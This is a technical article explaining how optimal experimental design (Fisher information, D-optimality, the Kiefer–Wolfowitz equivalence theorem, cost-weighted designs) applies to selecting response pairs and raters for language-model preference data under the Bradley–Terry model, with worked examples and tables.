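# Choosing Raters and Response Pairs for Preference Data by Optimal Experimental Design

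## Preference data as an experiment

Preference data record which of two responses to a prompt a person judged better. Companies that build language models collect these records to adjust a model that already writes fluently, so that it gives the kind of answer people want. Each record costs money because somebody has to read the prompt and both responses, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose which responses to show and whom to ask. Optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics that dates back to 1918, is the theory of making such choices so that the resulting estimates are as precise as the budget allows.

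### From a choice to a trained model

A comparison consists of a prompt and two candidate responses. A rater picks the better response, and that choice is called a label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early, well-documented use of labels, in which OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to imitate them. They then ranked model responses to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine responses at a time. OpenAI used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. Finally, the language model answered prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifted the language model toward answers with higher scores. This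 procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Ranking several responses produces many comparisons with little labeling effort. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36, but those 36 comparisons provide much less information than 36 separate labels. Ouyang and colleagues found the comparisons within one ranking so strongly correlated that a reward model trained on them in shuffled order overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they trained on each ranking as one unit instead. Other projects show raters two responses and ask for an answer on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", which developers often reduce to a choice between A and B before training.

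Developers now buy labels under commercial contracts with set delivery schedules. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a smaller contract as costing about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks and a good part of the early batches thrown away. Labels also lose value as models change, because the responses being compared should come from the model in training or a closely related one. Many newcomers avoid the expense. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used an existing public reward model and no newly collected human labels, so it depends on whatever comparisons and raters went into that model. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and machine judgments they use, though Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI still employs human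 raters.

### The Bradley–Terry model and DPO

A label is one of two words, A or B, while a reward model puts out a number. The link between them is usually the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. The model assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

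Suppose A has a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.6. The difference is 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so about 80 of every 100 labels on this comparison should favour A. If the scores were equal, the labels should split evenly. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing, and labels cannot be used to measure absolute quality. To fit the reward model, a developer looks for the scores that make the collected labels most probable.

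The reinforcement-learning step then needs a brake. The reward model is reliable only for responses that resemble those the raters saw, and a language model in pursuit of high scores can wander off into text where the scores mean little. Call the language model, seen as a distribution over responses to a prompt, the policy π. Developers maximize the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the policy they started with, π_ref:

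$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a shortcut on the fact that the best policy for this objective has a known form. It is proportional to π_ref(y|x) multiplied by exp(r(x,y)/τ). Solved for the score, this gives τ log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

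$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right).$$

This expression contains no reward model, so a developer can fit the policy directly to the labels, much as one would fit a classifier, and skip the reinforcement learning. This method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), uses less computation than RLHF but still needs labels and relies on the same assumption about how raters choose.

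### What a fixed budget leaves open

InstructGPT's data included four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. That makes about 200,000 to 1.2 million possible comparisons, and any of some 40 raters could have judged each one. A developer who pays for each label separately will buy a small part of the possible labels, which leaves a lot of room to choose the comparisons and the raters.

The choice of which comparisons to label, and who labels them, matters for two reasons. First, some comparisons set a good answer against a hopeless one, so every rater gives the same label and the developer learns almost nothing for the money. Second, raters differ. One may be careful and another hurried, a lawyer can see an error in a legal answer that most people would miss, and two equally careful people may like different things. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,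 a survey written for statisticians, treat the choice of comparisons and raters as one design problem, in which the developer looks for the pairing of comparison and rater that adds the most information about the reward model to what the existing labels provide.

The usual alternative is to draw comparisons at random and send them to whichever raters are available. Random collection is cheap to run and commits the developer to very little. To improve on it by calculation, the developer has to specify in advance what the labels are for.

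### Optimal experimental design

In *Kirstine Smith, Statistical Pioneer*, the statistician Sharon Lohr explains the basic problem with a farming example. An experimenter wants to learn how crop yield depends on the amount of a new fertilizer, can afford only a limited number of fields, and must decide how much fertilizer to give each one. Suppose there are ten fields, yield follows a straight line, and all fields are equally noisy. The most precise estimate of the slope then comes from giving five fields the lowest dose and five the highest. Spacing the ten doses evenly from lowest to highest makes the variance of the estimated slope about two and a half times as large.

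The Danish statistician Kirstine Smith worked out the theory for curves up to the sixth degree in *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values* (Smith, 1918). She asked how to choose observations so that "a limited number of them may give the maximum amount of knowledge". The best design puts all observations at just enough places to determine the constants of the curve, but she warned that such a design cannot be used to check whether the curve has the assumed shape. In the example, a researcher with five fields at each end could not tell that yield peaks in the middle and then falls. Smith therefore also studied a compromise, with observations spread evenly over the range and extra ones at the ends.

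Chernoff (1953), in *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters*, extended the idea to a much wider class of experiments, using a criterion based on Fisher information, a measure of how much an observation can reveal about an unknown parameter. Chernoff also covered experiments that differ in price, where the experimenter has a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of observations. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz then made optimal designs practical to compute. They described a design by the share of observations taken at each point. *Optimum Designs in Regression Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1959) shows that the usual equally spaced designs need over 38% more observations than the best design to estimate the leading coefficient of a cubic curve with the same precision. *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1960) proves that two seemingly different criteria,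 one about the parameters as a whole and one about the worst prediction, select the same designs.

Preference data fit this scheme well, with a comparison in place of a dose and a label in place of a harvest. If the score is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the text of a response, the Bradley–Terry model becomes a logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. The developer can compute that difference for every comparison before paying any raters. The connection is older than language models. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* notes that a version with linear predictors can answer optimal design questions. According to the slides of Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, well-chosen comparisons could save 80% of the labelling cost.

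### The argument for letting a criterion decide

A design criterion is a formula that scores a planned set of labels by how precise the resulting estimates would be. The case for using such a formula to choose both the comparisons and the raters rests on five premises. The first four give the formula something definite to optimize. If any of them fails, the computer still returns a design, but for a different problem from the developer's. The fifth concerns whether the optimization is worth the effort.

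1. Labels follow a known response model. This is false if raters' choices depend on something that the model leaves out, such as the order or length of the responses. Noise alone is no objection. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same comparisons again after three days and came down on the same side in 68% of 75 cases. That sounds bad, but a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and faces nothing but 80-to-20 choices, would repeat a choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%. The harder matter is whether the inconsistency varies with the score difference as the formula requires. The popularity of the formula is weak evidence for that, since part of its appeal is mathematical: *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) derives it as the simplest model, by an explicit measure, that meets certain plausible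 constraints.

2. The developer has fixed the quantity to estimate. This is false if nobody has decided whose preferences the score should represent, or what the raters should be judging. The InstructGPT raters had to infer what the author of each prompt wanted, while those in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer that they themselves would rather receive. These are different quantities, and a precise estimate of one may be a poor estimate of the other. Ouyang and colleagues were frank that their procedure aligned the model with a specific group, mostly their own raters and researchers. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, among them an average over everyone and a separate score for each subgroup, and regard the choice between them as the central statistical challenge.

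3. The response model includes the ways in which raters differ. This is false if, for example, the model allows only for differences in care when raters in fact disagree about what makes a response good. A common model gives each rater a rationality parameter β, which multiplies the score difference. With a difference of 1.4, a rater with β = 1 picks the better response 80% of the time and one with β = 0.5 only 67% of the time, but both are assumed to be reading the same underlying score. A similar difficulty arises when language models do the judging in place of people. According to *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026), a comparison can look highly informative about human preferences when part of what it reveals is the judge's own bias.

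4. The developer knows the price of each label. This is false if the cost of a usable label becomes clear only after the money has gone. Chernoff's theory copes with unequal prices, and they are certainly unequal: a civil rights attorney can earn $400 an hour training models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In early December 2026 the job site behind AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform advertising $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance and another advertising $24. An hourly wage is still not the price of a label. One also needs to know how long a comparison takes and how many answers will survive quality checks. The researchers in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of 972 judgments, about one in six.

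5. The gain over random collection exceeds the cost of selecting. This is false if random comparisons are nearly as informative as chosen ones, or if generating and scoring extra candidates costs more than the labels it saves. The results so far point both ways. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labels, and the algorithms in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which derive from an experimental design objective, consistently improved on earlier ones. Yet the experiments in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) showed little or no benefit over random sampling for DPO, though they covered a single selection strategy and models of at most seven billion parameters. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, offers one reason why selection might disappoint.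 Lee's subject is the use of human judgments to compare finished models, and there, when all types of prompt are about equally informative, no way of dividing the labels among them does much better than simple proportional allocation.

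## How much one comparison reveals

Selecting comparisons saves money only if some labels reveal more than others. Statisticians measure what a label reveals by its Fisher information, the quantity behind Chernoff's criterion. A label carries a lot of information about an unknown number θ if a small change in θ would change the label's probability a lot. The slides of Stanford's course formally define Fisher information as the expected value of the negative second derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ. Under the Cramér–Rao bound, an unbiased estimate from n independent labels has a variance of at least 1/(nI), where I is the Fisher information of one label.

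For preference data the calculation is short. Let z be the feature difference, the features of response A minus those of response B, and let θ be the list of weights that turns features into a score. The score difference is then zᵀθ, and a rater prefers A with probability p = σ(zᵀθ). Write y = 1 for a label that favours A and y = 0 for one that favours B. The log-probability of the label is

$$\log P(y) = y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

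Its first derivative with respect to θ is (y − p)z, the gap between label and prediction multiplied by the feature difference. A second differentiation removes y and leaves −p(1−p)zzᵀ. With the sign reversed, the Fisher information of one label is

$$I(\theta) = p(1-p)\, z z^{\top}.$$

Here zzᵀ is a square table of the products of every two entries of z. The information from independent labels adds up, and with many labels the inverse of the sum approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. A single label gives information only along z, so one comparison cannot reveal all the weights.

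The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the label. It equals 0.25 when raters split evenly, 0.09 when they split 90 to 10 and about 0.01 when they split 99 to 1. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, liken a lopsided comparison to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's ability. The factor zzᵀ grows with the square of the feature difference. If two responses differ by a single word, z is close to zero, and a label on them reveals almost nothing about what raters value, even if the raters split evenly. Increasing one factor tends to reduce the other, because responses with very different features usually also have very different scores.

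### One feature, worked through

Suppose responses differ in only one feature, whose true weight is θ = 1. The information is then z²p(1−p). The last column gives the number of labels needed to reduce the standard error of the estimated weight to 0.1.

| Feature difference z | Raters who choose the better response | p(1−p) | Information | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.248 | 0.01 | 10,100 |
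| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.28 | 350 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 | 1,130 |

The near-tie at z = 0.2 has the least predictable label in the table, but that label is by far the least informative. A label at z = 2.4 gives 44 times as much information, and even one at z = 6, where about one rater in 400 dissents, gives nine times as much.

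Suppose the true weight were 1.5 instead of 1. At z = 0.2, the share of raters who choose the better response would rise from 55% to 57%, a change that takes thousands of labels to detect. At z = 2.4, the share who choose the worse response would fall from 8% to under 3%, and a few hundred labels would be enough to detect that. At z = 6, the share who choose the worse response would fall almost to zero, but it is already so small at a weight of 1 that a developer would hardly notice the change.

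The information peaks where z(2p − 1) = 2, which gives z ≈ 2.4 and p ≈ 0.92. For other values of θ, the best feature difference is about 2.4/θ, but the level of agreement stays the same. With one weight to estimate and a wide enough choice of responses, the best comparison is one that about 92% of raters agree on.

The 92% figure changes when the developer has more to estimate. For example, raters may favour whichever response they see first, and a developer can allow for this by adding a constant to the score difference. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, work out the best design for estimating a constant and one weight together. That design puts half the observations where p is 0.176 and half where p is 0.824. Their rough guide is that an informative experiment keeps probabilities between 0.15 and 0.85. With or without the constant, the best comparisons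 are far from a tie.

### When to ask about near-ties

Developers often hear that they should label the pairs whose outcome is hardest to predict. This advice works for preference data if all feature differences have the same length and the developer knows equally little about every direction, but it can be badly wrong when the lengths vary, as in the table. Stanford's slides, which phrase it as "Measure where uncertainty is highest", derive it from the Rasch model used in educational testing. In that model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the student's ability minus the question's difficulty. Ability enters the same way for every question, so the equivalent of z is always 1, and only p(1−p) is left to maximize. The best question is then one that the student has an even chance of getting right. For pairs, the slides' own formula also includes zzᵀ, and Liu and colleagues likewise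 ask for a large feature contrast as well as a probability not too close to 0 or 1.

The opposite rule, also in use, picks the pairs with the largest difference in predicted score. Shen and colleagues describe both rules, which depend on z only through the predicted score.

With several features, two responses can tie without being alike. Atkinson and Woods point out that, when two features have equal weights, equal and opposite differences cancel, so p stays at 0.5 however large the differences are. Suppose answer A is ahead by 3 on accuracy, answer B is ahead by 3 on friendliness, and both weights are 1. Raters split evenly, and one label carries 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 units of information about the difference between the two weights, five times the best figure in the table. The label is therefore very informative about how raters trade one feature off against the other, but not about how much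 they care about both, since weights of 5 and 5 would produce the same tie. Language models allow many such trade-offs. The representation in LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, has 4,096 features. Near-ties are therefore worth looking for when the responses are very different, but usually not when they are similar.

The advice is better justified when the developer cares more about which of two close responses is better than about the exact weights. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* aims to predict the preferred response correctly in every pair. Suppose the plausible values for one score difference run from 1 to 5, and for another from −0.1 to 0.3. The order of the first pair is already settled because its whole range is above zero, but the second pair needs more labels because its range includes zero. A criterion based only on reducing uncertainty about θ would use labels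 to narrow the wider range. The paper's ideal design instead divides the standard error of each score difference by the size of that difference, and minimizes the largest of these ratios.

The closer the scores of two responses, the more labels it takes to order them correctly. A lower bound from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) implies that ordering a pair correctly with 95% confidence takes at least 82 labels when the scores differ by 0.2 and at least two when they differ by 2.

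Even then, the close pair may not be the best one to show raters. In the one-feature example, the order of two responses that lie 0.2 apart depends only on whether θ is positive or negative, and labels at z = 2.4 narrow θ down far faster than labels on that pair. Asking about the near-tie makes most sense when other comparisons give no information about it, for instance when each response has its own score and shares no features with the rest. In simulations of that kind by Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, 2026), picking the least predictable pairs recovered rankings best, except at the highest noise level.

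### Ignorance and disagreement

A prediction of 50% can mean that raters disagree, or that the developer does not yet know what they think. Suppose 1,000 raters have judged one comparison and 500 of them chose A. On a second comparison, of an unfamiliar kind, the developer is sure that 90% of raters will favour the same response but does not know which one. In both cases, the best forecast is a 50% chance that the next label is A, so the predictive entropy, a measure of how unpredictable that label is, is one bit, the maximum for a two-way choice.

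The next label on the well-studied comparison will add almost no information, because the raters are divided and a 1,001st opinion will not change that. On the unfamiliar comparison, a handful of labels will settle which response raters prefer or whether they are divided. Researchers call uncertainty that more data can remove epistemic, or reducible, and the rest aleatoric, or irreducible. Predictive entropy doesn't distinguish the two, so a developer who selects by it would treat both comparisons as equally useful. It also misranks the labels in the one-feature table, since the label at z = 0.2 has an entropy of 0.99 bits and the far more informative one at z = 2.4 has only 0.41.

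Expected information gain subtracts the irreducible part:

$$\text{gain} = H(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(y \mid \theta)\big].$$

H(y) is the predictive entropy. The second term is the entropy that would remain if the developer knew θ, averaged over the values of θ that are still plausible. For the divided raters, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. For the unfamiliar comparison, a 90-to-10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A comparison is good by this measure when the developer cannot predict its outcome but raters will largely agree on it.

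Expected information gain and Fisher information are close relatives. If the developer's beliefs about θ roughly follow a normal distribution with covariance Σ, the gain from one label is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(1 + p(1-p)\, z^{\top}\Sigma z\big).$$

The formula includes both factors of Fisher information, but it weights z by the developer's remaining uncertainty about θ, since zᵀΣz is the current variance of the predicted score difference. A comparison's expected gain shrinks as labels come in, whereas its Fisher information at a given θ does not change. In the one-feature example, a label at z = 2.4 yields about 0.075 bits when the standard deviation of θ is 0.5, and about 0.003 bits once it has fallen to 0.1.

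The approximation fails when the developer knows very little. An answer of A or B can convey at most one bit, but at a predicted tie the formula gives more than one bit once the standard deviation of the score difference exceeds about 3.5. The developer then has to average over the plausible values of θ directly.

Both measures can mislead when the response model is wrong about the raters. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error. In Xing's model, attention multiplies the score difference by a factor β that varies between comparisons. The information about the true score difference is then β²p(1−p), so a near-even comparison needs 25 times as many labels at β = 0.2 as at β = 1. At β = 0, raters choose at random, so the label has maximal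 entropy but carries no information. A careless rater has a similar effect to a low β. Labels on one comparison reveal only the product of β and the score difference, so more labels of the same kind cannot distinguish a hidden error from a tie. Xing suggests studying whether more time, better access to information or help from AI would let raters see differences they now miss.

There is little evidence so far that this happens on a large scale. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers, and looked for circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the votes' log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone. Uneven attention could produce such circles, but Xing acknowledges that pooling the votes of different people on different prompts could too.

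### Designing with θ unknown

All these calculations use θ, but the developer is paying for labels because θ is unknown. Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006), in *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, called this the design dependence problem and considered it largely unresolved. In some experiments, the best design doesn't depend on the unknown values. The farmer who estimates a straight line should use the lowest and highest doses whatever the slope is, and *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty* (2026) describes something similar for a class of gamma models, which statisticians use for positive quantities such as costs. For the Bradley–Terry model, the best design does depend on the unknown scores. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) therefore treats the search for it as a family of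 optimization problems, one for each possible setting of the scores.

A wrong guess of the weight can waste many labels, and guessing too low wastes more than guessing too high. Atkinson and Woods computed the best designs for weights of 0.5, 1 and 2, and then tried each design on the other weights. A developer who guesses 0.5 when the true weight is 2 gets an efficiency of 5.72%, and so needs about 17 times as many labels as with the right design. Guessing 2 when the true weight is 0.5 still gives an efficiency of 41.52%. Too low a guess is worse because it leads to pairs so far apart that nearly every rater gives the same answer, while too high a guess leads to pairs that are only somewhat too close.

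A developer can use a single best guess of θ and accept the risk that it is wrong, which gives a locally optimal design. Another option is to average the criterion over a prior distribution, a list of plausible values of θ with their probabilities. A wider prior tends to produce a design with more varied comparisons. A cautious developer could instead choose the design that does best in the worst case, but Atkinson and Woods warn that very improbable values of θ may then dominate the choice.

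The remaining option is to collect some labels, re-estimate θ, choose the next comparisons and repeat. Shen and colleagues do this by plugging the current reward model's predictions into p(1−p). This works least well in the early rounds, because a new reward model with weights near zero predicts about 50% for every pair. p(1−p) is then about the same for every pair, so the method chooses the pairs with the largest feature differences. This amounts to guessing too low a weight, which is the more harmful kind of mistake. Choosing the first batch at random, or for a moderate spread of feature differences, would limit the harm.

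Khuri and colleagues note that adapting the design is feasible only if the results of each stage arrive quickly. With six weekly deliveries, as in Lambert's example, a developer could revise the design at most five times.

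## Criteria for choosing a set of comparisons

A label gives information only along the difference between its two responses' features, so the value of a comparison depends on which others are in the set. Suppose a developer ranks all candidate comparisons by Fisher information and buys labels for the top thousand. If each one pairs a long, accurate answer with a short, wrong one, the developer will learn how much raters value length and accuracy together, but almost nothing about how much they value either one alone.

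A design therefore covers the whole set. It gives comparison i a share w_i of the labels, and the shares add up to one. Write v_i for p_i(1−p_i), the variance of a label on comparison i. The average information per label is then

$$M(w) = \sum_i w_i\, v_i\, z_i z_i^{\top},$$

and with N labels the covariance of the estimated weights is approximately M(w)⁻¹/N. The best shares do not depend on the budget because, as *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) points out, multiplying M by a constant leaves the optimum of every standard criterion unchanged. A larger budget buys more labels in the same proportions.

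*Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) calls a design continuous if its shares can be any fractions, and exact if they must be whole multiples of 1/N. Only exact designs can be carried out, but continuous ones are much easier to optimize because the problem is convex, so a design that no small change can improve is optimal. To estimate d weights, a developer needs at least d different comparisons and never more than d(d+1)/2. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, that means between 4,096 and about 8.4 million comparisons.

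### Four ways to measure uncertainty

After N labels, the weights still plausible fill an ellipsoid around the estimate. Its longest axis points along the combination of weights that the labels constrain least. To compare two ellipsoids of different shapes, the developer has to reduce each to a single number, and the main criteria differ in which number they use.

| Criterion | Formula | What it makes as small as possible |
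|---|---|---|
| D-optimality | maximize det M(w) | the volume of the ellipsoid |
| A-optimality | minimize tr M(w)⁻¹ | the average variance of the weights |
| E-optimality | maximize the smallest eigenvalue of M(w) | the longest axis |
| G-optimality | minimize the largest zᵢᵀM(w)⁻¹zᵢ | the variance of the worst predicted score difference |

The choice of criterion can change the design. Suppose there are two weights, their estimates are uncorrelated, and three designs are available.

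| Variances of the two weights | Product (D) | Sum (A) | Larger one (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | **9** | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 5 | 10 | **7** | 5 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 8 | **4** |

D-optimality suits features that have no natural unit, such as the numbers inside a language model. Huan and colleagues note that a D-optimal design stays optimal under any invertible linear change of the parameters, which is not true in general of the other criteria. If a developer measures length in words instead of thousands of words, the weight on length becomes a thousand times smaller and its variance a million times smaller. An A-optimal design would therefore largely stop using labels to estimate that weight, while the D-optimal design would not change.

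A-optimality makes sense when the weights share a scale and the developer wants to know the weights themselves, for instance to publish how much raters value accuracy, clarity and politeness, each scored from 1 to 5. E-optimality is for a developer who doesn't know which combination of weights will matter later and wants to avoid estimating any combination badly. G-optimality suits a reward model that must predict every comparison on a known list reasonably well. If only one trade-off matters, such as accuracy against friendliness, a related criterion, c-optimality, minimizes the variance of the estimate for that combination. A developer can also weight errors by their effect on the policy.

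Maximizing the trace of M, which is the total information, is not a substitute for any of these criteria. The design with the largest trace puts every label on the single most informative comparison and leaves all other directions unmeasured. Huan and colleagues warn that maximizing this trace is not the same as minimizing the trace of the inverse of M.

### The equivalence theorem

There are infinitely many designs, so nobody can show that one is optimal by comparing it with all the others. The theorem that Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 replaces that task with one calculation per comparison. Define

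$$g_i(w) = v_i\, z_i^{\top} M(w)^{-1} z_i.$$

Divided by N, this is the variance of the predicted probability p_i, relative to the variance of a single label. A design is D-optimal if and only if

$$g_i(w) \le d \quad \text{for every candidate comparison } i,$$

and then g_i equals d for every comparison that receives labels.

To see why, suppose we move a small share of the labels to comparison i, taking them from all comparisons in proportion to their current shares. The logarithm of det M then changes at the rate g_i − d, so a comparison with g_i above d should get more labels. If there is no such comparison, no small change increases det M, and because the problem is convex, no large change does either.

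The theorem is called an equivalence theorem because a D-optimal design also minimizes the largest g_i, which is the worst prediction variance. The average of g_i, weighted by the shares, is d for every design, so the largest g_i is at least d, and a D-optimal design attains this minimum. In linear regression with equal noise, this is G-optimality. For preference data, the prediction variances are multiplied by v_i, so a D-optimal design need not minimize the unweighted variance in the table of criteria.

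The theorem also helps with designs that are not quite optimal. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, define the D-efficiency of a design w, relative to the optimal design w*, as

$$\left(\frac{\det M(w)}{\det M(w^*)}\right)^{1/d}.$$

A design with an efficiency of one half needs twice as many labels as the best design. *Differential evolution variants for Searching D- and A-optimal designs* (2022) notes that one can compute a lower bound on this efficiency without knowing the best design. One such bound is d divided by the largest g_i. If the largest g_i is 5% above d, the design is at least 95% efficient, and a developer can reasonably stop searching.

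### Labels at different prices

Suppose a label on comparison i costs c_i, and let s_i be the share of the money, not of the labels, that goes to it. A budget B buys Bs_i/c_i labels on that comparison, so the total information is

$$B \sum_i s_i\, \frac{v_i}{c_i}\, z_i z_i^{\top}.$$

This has the same form as before, with v_i/c_i, the information per unit of cost, in place of v_i. Write M_c for the sum without the factor B. The optimality condition becomes

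$$v_i\, z_i^{\top} M_c^{-1} z_i \le d\, c_i.$$

A comparison that costs three times as much as another is worth including only if it adds at least three times as much information to the rest of the design.

For example, suppose a label comparing two legal answers costs $20 and one comparing two everyday answers costs $2. Only these two comparisons are available, there are two weights to estimate, and the budget is $1,000. The D-optimal plan spends half the budget on each comparison, whatever the prices. Here that buys 25 legal labels and 250 everyday ones.

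A developer may be short of time as well as money. *Approximate D-optimal Experimental Design with Simultaneous Size and Cost Constraints* (Harman and Benková, 2014) studies designs that limit both the number of observations and their total cost. If the raters in the example have time for only 200 labels, the best plan is about 33 legal and 167 everyday labels. The time limit shifts spending toward the expensive comparison, because the developer can no longer make up for having few expensive labels by buying many cheap ones.

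### Three responses to one prompt

Now suppose a prompt has three responses with scores r₁, r₂ and r₃, and no features in common. Only differences between scores affect the labels, so there are two numbers to estimate. With r₃ fixed at zero, the information matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} a+b & -a \\ -a & a+c \end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = v_{12}w_{12},\; b = v_{13}w_{13},\; c = v_{23}w_{23},$$

and its determinant is ab + ac + bc. Each term stands for two pairs that together link all three responses. Röttger and colleagues use the general form of this result, in which the determinant for any number of responses is a sum over all the minimal ways to link them.

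If the responses are equally good, every v is 1/4, and the determinant is (w₁₂w₁₃ + w₁₂w₂₃ + w₁₃w₂₃)/16. Since the shares add up to one, the expression in brackets equals (1 − w₁₂² − w₁₃² − w₂₃²)/2. It is largest, at 1/3, when each pair gets one third of the labels. A developer who uses only two pairs does best by giving each of them half the labels, which makes the expression 1/4. The efficiency relative to the equal three-way split is √(3/4), or 87%, so leaving out one pair requires about 15% more labels to reach the same determinant.

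Next, let the scores be evenly spaced, with a gap δ between neighbours. In a guess-and-check approach that Kiefer and Wolfowitz recommend, one finds a promising design and then tests it with the theorem. Take the design that gives half the labels to each neighbouring pair and none to the two extremes. Leaving out the factor 1/N, the estimated gap between two neighbours has variance 2/v₁₂. The two gaps come from separate labels, so their variances add up, and the estimated difference between the extremes has variance 4/v₁₂. The theorem requires

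$$g_{13} = \frac{4v_{13}}{v_{12}} \le 2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad v_{13} \le \tfrac12 v_{12}.$$

For a score difference of δ, v equals 1/(2 + 2 cosh δ), where cosh δ is the average of e^δ and e^(−δ). The extremes differ by 2δ, and cosh 2δ = 2cosh²δ − 1, so the condition becomes

$$\cosh^2\delta - \cosh\delta - 1 \ge 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \cosh\delta \ge \frac{1+\sqrt5}{2}.$$

The pair made up of the best and worst responses should get no labels once δ exceeds about 1.06 on the log-odds scale, where cosh δ equals the golden ratio, about 1.618. At that threshold, 74% of raters prefer the better of two neighbours and 89% prefer the best response to the worst.

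Below the threshold, setting the derivative of the determinant to zero gives each neighbouring pair a share v₁₃/(4v₁₃ − v₁₂) of the comparisons, and the pair of extremes gets the rest.

| Gap between neighbours | Best share for the extremes | Efficiency of equal thirds | Efficiency of neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 100% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 99.8% | 92% |
| 1 | 6% | 96% | 99.8% |
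| 2 | 0% | 77% | 100% |

Dropping a pair that 89% of raters agree on makes sense, even though the best comparison for a single weight had 92% agreement. All feature differences here have the same length, so a larger score difference only makes the label more predictable. With a single weight, a larger score difference also came with a larger feature difference.

The table also shows that the choice of design matters little when the responses are close in quality. At a gap of 1, dividing the labels equally loses only 4%, even though the optimal design is very different.

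### Designs that form a path

One can draw any such design as a graph, with a dot for each response and a line for each pair that gets labels. With m responses there are m − 1 score differences to estimate, so the design needs at least m − 1 pairs, and their lines must connect all the dots. *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model* (Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe, 2019) proves that if a D-optimal design uses only m − 1 pairs, the graph is a path and every pair gets the same share of the labels. The smallest nontrivial case is the neighbours-only design for three responses.

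Their condition for optimality also implies that the path follows the ranking, from the best response to the second best and so on down to the worst. Put the responses in that order. The path is optimal if, for every two responses i and j,

$$v_{ij} \sum_{k=i}^{j-1} \frac{1}{v_{k,k+1}} \le 1.$$

For three evenly spaced responses, this means v₁₃ must be at most half of v₁₂. The threshold is also 1.06 for longer evenly spaced rankings, because the condition is easier to meet for responses that are further apart.

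The theorem rules out a convenient design, the star, which compares every response with one fixed reference answer. A star also uses m − 1 pairs, but with four or more responses it is never D-optimal, whatever the scores are.

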